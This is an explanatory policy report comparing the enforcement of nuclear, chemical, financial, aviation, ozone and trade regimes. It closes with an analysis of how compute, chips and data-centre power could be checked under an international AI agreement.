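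Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members, including China and Russia, voted to continue the relief and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A later attempt also failed. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Nichols (2025) reported in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* that they include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, asset freezes and travel bans.

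Snapback restored the sanctions but did not ensure that they were applied. China and Russia say the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback and that the Council's consideration of Iran ended in October 2025. They have blocked the Council's sanctions committee from working, and it had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. They also rejected eight candidates for the committee's panel of experts, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

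On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although 11 members supported it. The sanctions remain in force, as AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) notes, but nobody at the UN is investigating who breaks them. The same day, the US government imposed its own sanctions on digital currency companies that it accused of helping Iran.

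### The second referral and the position in late 2026

The board still had not reported its June 2025 finding to the Council. Under the Statute it "shall" do so, but there is no deadline. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, the board held back five times between June 2025 and June 2026 to give Iran time to change course. There was a case for waiting, since the threat of a referral was one of the board's few bargaining tools, but it meant that diplomacy determined when the board would carry out a legal duty.

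Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told its board in November 2025 that Iran had let inspectors return to many undamaged facilities that autumn (IAEA, 2025). But a new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the board noted that the agency had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for a year and that, by normal standards, a check was "long overdue" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

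The board finally reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The referral imposed no new sanctions, and IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that any further measures could be vetoed.

Iran says inspectors lack access because its sites were attacked. A US diplomat replied that IAEA inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a more constant war. The agency has acknowledged that the strikes created an unprecedented situation. Iran could tell the agency where the uranium is without letting anyone into a bombed building, but it may fear that the information would reach the governments that bombed it. Inspections depend on states sharing secrets like this, which a state under attack has reason to withhold.

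As of 13 November, the only site inspectors had visited recently was the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. On 12 November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, had called on the authorities to discuss leaving the NPT. The foreign ministry said that Iran was still a member and that no decision to leave had been communicated, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

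### North Korea and the right to leave

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if the member itself judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A member's comprehensive safeguards agreement normally ends with its membership, so withdrawal also removes the inspectors.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times, and in early 1993 the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal took effect, and froze its reactors under a 1994 deal with the United States.

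That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon. The Council tightened the sanctions repeatedly until 2017, and China voted in favour each time.

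The inspectors caught a false declaration within months of their first visits. Other governments had more than three years between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test, but failed to use that time. The agreement on sanctions later broke down too. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in March 2024 a Russian veto ended 14 years of UN expert monitoring of the existing ones.

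### Chemical weapons and equal duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, applies the same rules to every member. Each must declare and destroy its chemical weapons and either destroy or convert the factories that made them. The convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 500 staff and a yearly budget of roughly €80 million to check compliance.

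Eight members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them. Inspectors checked the stocks, sealed the stores and monitored the destruction plants until all the agents were destroyed. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017. The United States destroyed the last declared stock in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Neither country faced a penalty for being late, probably because both were powerful and could show steady progress.

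Inspectors can watch a chemical shell being destroyed, but it is much harder to establish that a country has not hidden others. Ordinary chemical factories also handle many of the ingredients of poison gas, so the OPCW inspects a selection of civilian plants every year. If a country is suspected of cheating elsewhere, the convention allows for a challenge inspection, which is on paper one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms treaty.

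Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers, a compromise known as managed access.

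No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the accused might have moved the evidence or demand an inspection in return. A search that found nothing would also make the suspect look innocent. A 1998 US law weakened the right further by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibiting inspectors from taking samples out of the country. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after nearly 30 years nobody knows whether it works.

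### What happened in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syrian government targets, and Russia helped negotiate an alternative. Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. The Security Council unanimously ordered it to cooperate. Ships carried the last of the declared stock out of the country in June 2014, during its civil war. The OPCW supplied the inspectors and procedures, but the threat of force and Russia's influence over its ally made Syria accept them.

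Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program. Chemical attacks continued, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW found the government responsible for several of them. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and later that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

The OPCW's members then bypassed the Council by voting 82 to 24, in June 2018, to let the organisation itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organisation. China voted against both measures but could not block either. The suspension was a serious public rebuke but had little material effect. Inspectors gained access to suspected undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December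 2024.

### Who can block what

Both organisations can investigate suspected violations and judge whether they occurred, but they depend on states to impose serious penalties. The table shows who decides at each stage of a nuclear case.

| Step | Who decides | Can one permanent member of the Security Council block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a site | The IAEA, within the safeguards agreement | No, but the inspected state can shut the gate |
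| Find non-compliance | The IAEA's board, by majority | No |
| Report it to the Council | The IAEA's board, by majority | No |
| Impose new UN sanctions | The Council, with nine votes and no veto | Yes |
| Renew the experts who monitor sanctions | The Council, with nine votes and no veto | Yes |
| Impose national sanctions | Each government for itself | No |

The Security Council can sometimes agree on sanctions. China supported them against Iran and North Korea for years, when it shared the aim of restraining both countries and could shape the resolutions. But a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions.

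Snapback is the best answer so far, because the permanent members gave up their veto over the sanctions before anyone knew whether they would need it. However, the Council had already imposed those sanctions once and only had to restore them, whereas a new regime would have to agree on its penalties from the start. It would also need to secure the staff and budget for monitoring the penalties in advance, or a later veto could leave them in place with nobody to check them.

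### What China accepted

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, after years of criticising the NPT as discriminatory. As one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, it has no duty under Article III to accept inspections, but all five have "voluntary offer" agreements with the IAEA. Under these agreements the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities, and the state may withdraw material from them, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. China's weapons sites are outside the system. China was the first of the five to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002, but its version mainly helps the IAEA detect secret programmes in other countries.

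The chemical convention required more of China. China and the United States ratified it in April 1997, just before it took effect. Inspectors have checked the former chemical weapons production facilities that China declared, and they regularly inspect its large chemical industry. China said it had no stockpile left, so the duty to destroy weapons was a lighter burden for it than for Russia or the United States. China also benefited because the convention obliges Japan to destroy, at its own expense, the hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions it abandoned in China during the Second World War.

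China has accepted foreign inspectors in sensitive industries when its main rivals accepted the same rules. But it has never allowed an outside check on the size of its nuclear arsenal, the area where it was furthest behind the United States and Russia.

### How long the regimes took to build

| Regime | Start | Result | Shock or bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | Access to nuclear technology in return for a promise of peaceful use |
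| NPT | UN resolution calling for a treaty, December 1961 | In force, March 1970 | The Cuban missile crisis and China's first test, then the bargain over technology and disarmament |
| Additional Protocol | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Model text, May 1997 | Proof that inspectors had missed a weapons programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | In force, April 1997 | Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War |

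The IAEA was the quickest to build, partly because its first job was modest. According to heise online, Eisenhower had imagined a bank that would lend nuclear material to states for peaceful purposes, but few wanted to take part. The agency gained most of its inspection work later, from the NPT. Governments were still cautious about committing themselves, so they gave the NPT an initial term of 25 years and made it permanent only in 1995.

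The chemical convention took 17 years, although governments had banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925. Verification was one of the main obstacles, because the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory until 1987, when it changed its position under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, without waiting for the treaty talks in Geneva to finish.

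## Enforcement through markets and trade in finance, aviation, ozone protection and the WTO

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors depend on governments to punish the violations they find, and a single veto in the Security Council can block that punishment. The regimes for finance, aviation, ozone protection and trade can enforce their rules without the Council. Their members can withhold something a violator wants, such as banking services, landing rights, industrial chemicals or low tariffs. None of the four relies on international inspectors with a right to enter private firms.

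| Regime | Legal basis | Who checks | Who decides | Cost of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF (finance) | A G7 declaration, no treaty | Experts from other members | All members, by consensus | Banks cut back or charge more |
| ICAO (aviation) | Chicago Convention, 1944 | ICAO's auditors | Each state, for its own airspace | Airlines lose routes |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Treaty of 1987 | Governments report, and scientists measure the air | The yearly meeting of members | Loss of trade or funding |
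| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Treaty in force since 1995 | The member that complains | A panel, usually of three experts | Tariffs on the violator's exports |

### How banks turn a FATF listing into a cost

The G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) by declaration in July 1989 because of the drug trade, according to FATF. No treaty has followed, and the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Members nevertheless promise to apply FATF's 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and to let other members evaluate how well they do so. Regional bodies extend the system to more than 200 jurisdictions.

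According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a FATF evaluation team of about five legal, financial and law enforcement experts usually spends ten working days in the country, examining its laws and how well they work. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report and settle its final wording.

FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix those weaknesses. The list had 18 entries after FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October 2026. The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to require stricter checks on business with Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF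 Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

Grey-listing hurts a country because banks become more cautious. FATF does not ask for stricter checks on grey-listed countries, and it discourages banks from dropping whole groups of customers (FATF's *grey list* (2026)). Suppose an American company pays a coffee exporter in Kenya, which FATF grey-listed in February 2024. The dollars probably pass through a large international bank that holds an account for the exporter's Kenyan bank. If criminals use that account, regulators may fine the large bank. Many such banks keep country ratings in their compliance software and update them when FATF publishes its lists. The exporter's payment may then need more documents and take longer, or the large bank may decide that the Kenyan bank's account is no longer worth keeping.

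Lagarda and Verastegui measured the effect in 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. Bank and investment inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, while outflows changed less. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Studies disagree. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) also found a large fall in inflows. But Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2009 study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, and several later studies had weak or mixed results. Lagarda and Verastegui's own figures cover only formal channels, so they would miss money that moved to cryptocurrency or informal dealers.

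Governments do react to FATF's lists. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. After FATF listed South Africa in February 2023, the country had to complete 22 tasks and then host a visit to prove that the reforms were real (allAfrica's *Financial Action Task Force Conducts On-Site Assessment in SA*, 2025). FATF removed it from the list in October 2025. This doesn't prove that criminals launder less money, because a country can pass a law and hardly use it. For that reason, the current round of evaluations gives more weight to results.

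### China's evaluations

China became a full member of FATF in 2007. In 2018, a team led by International Monetary Fund staff interviewed more than 900 people from over 100 institutions in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to the People's Bank of China's *FATF Publishes Mutual Evaluation Report on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Measures* (2019). Few foreign evaluators have probably had such broad access to Chinese financial institutions.

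China did poorly, falling short on 18 of the 40 recommendations, counting those it met only partially. Falling short on 20 would have triggered a review for the grey list. FATF's *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) described China's use of UN financial sanctions as poor and in need of fundamental reform. FDD (2019), a hawkish American think tank, pointed to failures to stop people from hiding money in shell companies, less than two weeks before a Chinese official took over FATF's presidency. China's central bank called the recommendations useful but said that some of the findings were inappropriate, partly because legal systems differ.

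China then made changes, and by November 2022 it was compliant or largely compliant on 31 recommendations and non-compliant on four, according to FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022). Since February 2026, new rules have required everyone in China to immediately stop providing money or financial services to targets on UN sanctions lists. A Chinese business expert quoted in Zhou and Ouyang's *Latest AML rules to lift security* (2026) said the rules would help the country prepare for its next evaluation. FATF's members may discuss that evaluation in February 2027, according to FATF's *Global Assessment Calendar*.

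The United States undergoes the same process. On 1 December 2026 FATF published a report that praised the American system as mature but found "longstanding gaps" in corporate transparency and in the regulation of businesses outside finance (Jarvis, *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*, 2026). China therefore accepts the same check as its main rival, as it did under the chemical weapons convention.

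It is much less certain that FATF could punish China or the United States. Membership does not protect a country, since FATF put Türkiye and South Africa on its grey list while both were members. But FATF has never listed an economy close to the size of China's or America's, and its members decide by consensus. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has also asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but it has not done so.

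### Aviation and the power to refuse a plane

ICAO's rules are based on the Chicago Convention, which has 193 members. Each country licenses its own pilots and certifies its own airlines and aircraft. Under Article 33, other members must accept those licences and certificates if the country applies standards at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Otherwise, they may turn its aircraft away.

Since 1999, ICAO has audited every member's aviation regulator. The auditors examine whether it has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing safety problems. The regulator itself inspects the airlines. ICAO publishes the scores and issues a public warning about any country whose government has not corrected a "significant safety concern" that ICAO found.

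Governments decide which foreign airlines to admit, and ICAO does not ground airlines on the basis of an audit. The governments of the largest markets also make their own assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators since 1992, and airlines from a country with the lower of its two ratings cannot start new services to the United States. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

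Thailand faced several of these decisions in 2015. Early that year, ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had not properly checked the airlines it certified. Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai carriers in March, ICAO issued its public warning in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December. Together, they created an urgent problem for a country that depends partly on tourism. The government replaced its aviation regulator with a new agency, which re-examined the airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's higher rating until 2025.

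The People's Republic of China took over China's seat at ICAO in 1971 and has participated actively since 1974. A Chinese official, Liu Fang, ran the organisation's secretariat from 2015 to 2021. China accepts the audits and has the higher FAA rating, so its airlines have had little reason to fear exclusion on safety grounds.

China has also used its power to refuse aircraft. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in five months, its regulator was the first to ground the model, two days before the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, well after American ones. Safety was a good reason for the original decision, but many observers suspected that trade tensions prolonged the grounding. A system in which each state decides for itself can't easily prevent such misuse.

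Western regulators have similar leverage over China. China's C919 airliner has carried passengers at home since 2023, but it needs approval from the FAA or its European counterpart before American or European airlines can fly it. In 2025 the head of the European agency expected approval to take another three to six years. China has let European specialists examine the aircraft because it wants to sell it abroad.

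This kind of enforcement is easier in aviation because almost everyone wants flights to be safe. A crash hurts the airline and its home country as well as the passengers, so a government gives up little by tightening its rules. The loss of a few routes would be less likely to persuade a state that believed it could gain a military or commercial lead by ignoring a safety rule.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund

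The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries outside the treaty, so they made members stop importing the chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and stop exporting to them starting in 1993. Members could also restrict products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its suppliers and some of its customers, unless it could show that it met the same limits.

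Those trade limits were not enough to persuade China and India to join. Both countries had large populations about to buy their first refrigerators, and they saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also received about ten extra years to meet most deadlines. Seven developed and seven developing countries govern the fund, and donors have contributed more than $4 billion.

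Members report their production and trade to the protocol's secretariat every year. If the figures show a violation or a government admits it cannot meet a deadline, a committee of ten members reviews the case and usually negotiates a plan to return to compliance. All members make the decision at their yearly meeting, where they can offer help, issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the chemicals.

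Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and linked international funding to its progress. Russia objected, but closed its remaining production by the end of 2000 with money from foreign donors. The case shows how trade restrictions and funding work together, since punishment alone will not make a country comply if it cannot afford to.

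China's early record was good. The fund agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to end its CFC production, and China shut its main plants in July 2007, two and a half years ahead of the deadline. It then made almost no CFCs, according to the data it reported.

### How scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China

After production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, ended everywhere in 2010, the only remaining emissions should have been leaks from old foam and equipment, which would shrink every year. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, to roughly 67,000 tonnes a year, and thought that someone was probably making the gas again. Their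 measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia, but their stations were too far away to identify a country.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then looked for the source and reported in July 2018 that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, mainly because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative.

The stronger evidence came from two monitoring stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues compared spikes in the readings with wind records. If levels of the gas rose whenever air arrived from one region, and atmospheric models could reproduce the pattern, they could estimate how much that region had released. They published their results in May 2019, and a later study by some of the same scientists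 extended them.

| Period | Estimated CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 6,400 |
| 2014–2017 | 13,400 |
| 2019 | 5,000 |

The increase of about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, where no station was close enough to detect it.

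Chinese officials acknowledged some illegal production but disputed the estimated scale. They inspected more than 1,000 foam companies in 2018, destroyed illegal workshops and tightened control of the raw materials. Their seizures amounted to tens of tonnes, far less than the scientists' estimates implied. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of a company that had bought the gas to ten months in prison.

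Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, and those from eastern China dropped below their earlier level. The timing makes it very likely that the inspections caused the fall, though this is difficult to prove. The other members discussed the scientists' findings at their yearly meetings and asked for more information, but they never formally found China in violation or took away any of its rights. The fund continued to pay China to phase out other chemicals.

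Beijing had several reasons to act. It had no evident interest in protecting the producers, who were breaking Chinese law and undercutting companies that obeyed it. Failing to act would also have put its reputation and future funding at risk. The outcome might have been different if a state programme had been the source.

The case is probably the best evidence that outsiders can catch a violation in China without entering a factory. But the first public warning came about five years after emissions rose, and identifying the region took another year. The scientists also depended on stations that happened to be in the right place. A similar source in much of Africa, South America or western China would have been harder to find.

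### Trade rulings and retaliation

The WTO relies on member governments, not inspectors, to identify violations. A government that believes another has broken the rules files a complaint, usually because its own exporters have lost business. If talks fail to settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel. The losing side can't block the panel's report, because members adopt it automatically unless every one of them, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

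A country that loses a WTO dispute gets a reasonable period to change its policy, often up to 15 months. If it does not, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the damage done. Governments choose their targets carefully to create political pressure. In 2003, the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. Before those tariffs took effect, President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs that the WTO had ruled illegal.

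China joined the WTO in December 2001 and has since faced about 50 complaints. One of the most important concerned rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China produced more than 90% of the world's supply at the time and limited exports with quotas and taxes, which made the metals cheaper for manufacturers in China than for those abroad. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in March 2012. China argued that it was conserving resources and protecting the environment, but lost before a WTO panel in March 2014 and on appeal that August. It abolished the quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes in May, without any retaliation by the complainants.

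In other cases China followed the wording of a ruling more than its purpose. A WTO panel found in 2012 that China discriminated against foreign payment card companies. China changed its rules, but it did not license a foreign company to process payments in yuan until 2020, when it approved American Express. The rare earths ruling also failed to end China's export restrictions permanently. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, citing national security.

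China has won cases too. In 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed it to impose tariffs on up to $3.6 billion of American goods a year because the United States had miscalculated anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Few bodies can rule against both powers, and the WTO's ability to do so is a large part of why Beijing accepted the system.

### How the United States stopped the appeals

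Losing parties could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. Its reports passed as automatically as panel reports, but appointing its members required consensus. The United States complained for years, under presidents of both parties, that the members were creating obligations governments had never agreed to. It blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the number of members fell below three, and the last one, Zhao Hong of China, finished her term in November 2020.

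A government that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to a body with no judges. The case then stops, because members cannot adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending. The United States did this in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China and three other members. Indonesia and others have done the same.

In 2020, China, the European Union and other members set up a substitute for the WTO's appeals body, with arbitrators hearing appeals between governments that have agreed to take part. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled against China in a dispute with the EU over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. China has kept accepting outside judgment in trade disputes after the United States stopped doing so. It has an interest in a system that protects its exports, but it cannot use the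 substitute against the United States, which has not joined.

A repair would be legally difficult. Naidu (2026) explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* that all members would have to accept a change to the WTO's consensus rule. Australia has argued that the treaty already allows a vote when consensus fails, but the separate dispute rules require consensus for appointments. The United States wants to limit outside review further. It has proposed an interpretation under which a panel could only take note when a government invokes national security to justify a measure. Three-quarters of the members would have to approve this interpretation. If they did, export controls on AI chips, which Washington defends on security grounds, would be almost impossible to challenge.

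### What members must control

All four regimes depend on members that control something others want and cannot easily get elsewhere. FATF's lists matter because a few large banks handle most international payments, especially in dollars. The FAA's ratings matter because airlines want to fly to the United States. In the early years of the Montreal Protocol, its members made and bought most of the world's CFCs.

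The small Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda lacked this kind of power. It won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, and arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua's consumers far more than the United States, so it received permission to suspend protection of American copyrights instead. The two governments still had not settled the dispute two decades after the ruling.

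For AI, the obvious thing to restrict is advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Robert Trager, a researcher at Oxford, and colleagues have proposed an AI regime, modelled partly on aviation, that would make access to markets and chips depend on good regulation. Al Ramiah and colleagues list eleven controls at chokepoints in the supply chain, from chip factories to the customers who rent computing power.

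A threat to withhold chips works best against a country that is receiving them. The United States already keeps its most advanced chips from China, so Beijing would lose little more by breaking an AI agreement. Washington could give China more to lose by selling it more chips on condition that it complied, much as the ozone fund made membership worthwhile for poorer countries. Those sales would reduce the American lead in computing power.

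Other countries would also need a way to pressure the United States, which makes the strongest models and designs most of the chips. China could restrict rare earths, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and the European Union could close its market to American AI services. Each measure would be expensive for whoever used it, and the American government has shown at the WTO that it will disable a system that rules against it too often.

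## What inspectors could check in AI development

Before governments can withhold chips or trade from a country that breaks an AI agreement, someone has to find the violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted the nuclear inspectors' method of checking what a state declares and looking for what it leaves out. An AI inspector would check that developers used their declared computing power as they said and within the rules, and that nobody was using a large amount of undeclared computing power, in a known data centre or a hidden one. Five kinds of evidence could help with these checks.

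| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many advanced chips exist and who bought most of them | Smuggled chips, rented chips and what anyone does with them | Usable now |
| Data centres and their power use | That a large site exists and is running | Small or disguised sites, and most of what a site computes | Satellites work now, but chip sensors are still in the laboratory |
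| Records of training runs | That a declared run happened as described | Runs that nobody declared | Prototypes |
| Tests of finished models | That a model has a dangerous ability | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | In use, with developers' consent |
| Reports from staff | That a secret project exists | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Could start quickly |

### Counting chips

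A register of chips would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's accounts of uranium. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies supply the chips' fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count most new chips as they leave. Scher and Thiergart (2025) think this would work better than searching for undeclared data centres, according to their paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

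Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

A sales record also identifies the buyer but not the user. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not request Nvidia's records until May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Since November 2026, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies have had to tell the US government who their end users are.

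Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be able to report their location. A House committee has passed it, and the Senate has put a version in its defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents such export checks as a chance to test methods for a later international agreement. But China would be very unlikely to accept a tracking system that only Washington controlled, so an agreement would need a version that both sides could examine.

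### A worked example: 10^26 operations

Laws and treaty proposals often measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and President Biden's order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. Ansari notes that both relied on developers to report their own figures.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations on chips that each sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice.

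- The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
- The developer therefore needs about 32,000 chips for the whole 90 days.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW), or about 150 MW with their servers and network. At that rate, 32,000 chips would draw 22 MW alone and 48 MW with that equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives a lower total of 32 MW. The site would thus use as much electricity as some 27,000 to 40,000 American homes, day and night, for three months.

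Nearly all that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Even a 10 MW site needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it. The example site would be three to five times the 10 MW threshold.

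The example run would also keep technicians busy with repairs, and any of them could reveal it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the system stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips and days, the example run would have about 1,400.

A determined state might still hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The operator could put the chips underground or beside a power-hungry smelter. It could also train the model on 8,000 chips over a year. These would draw 8 to 12 MW, close to the limit of what satellites reliably find. The model would then be ready nine months later, a serious delay in a race but perhaps an acceptable one for a secret programme.

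### What a known data centre is doing

Most large data centres do legitimate work, such as answering users' questions, so an inspector needs to tell that work apart from forbidden training. A power meter outside the chips is attractive because the operator can't reprogram it. But computing operations differ in how much energy they use, and an operator can run the declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for other work.

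Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much work this trick could hide. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6%. For 550,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 33,000 chips, enough for the example run.

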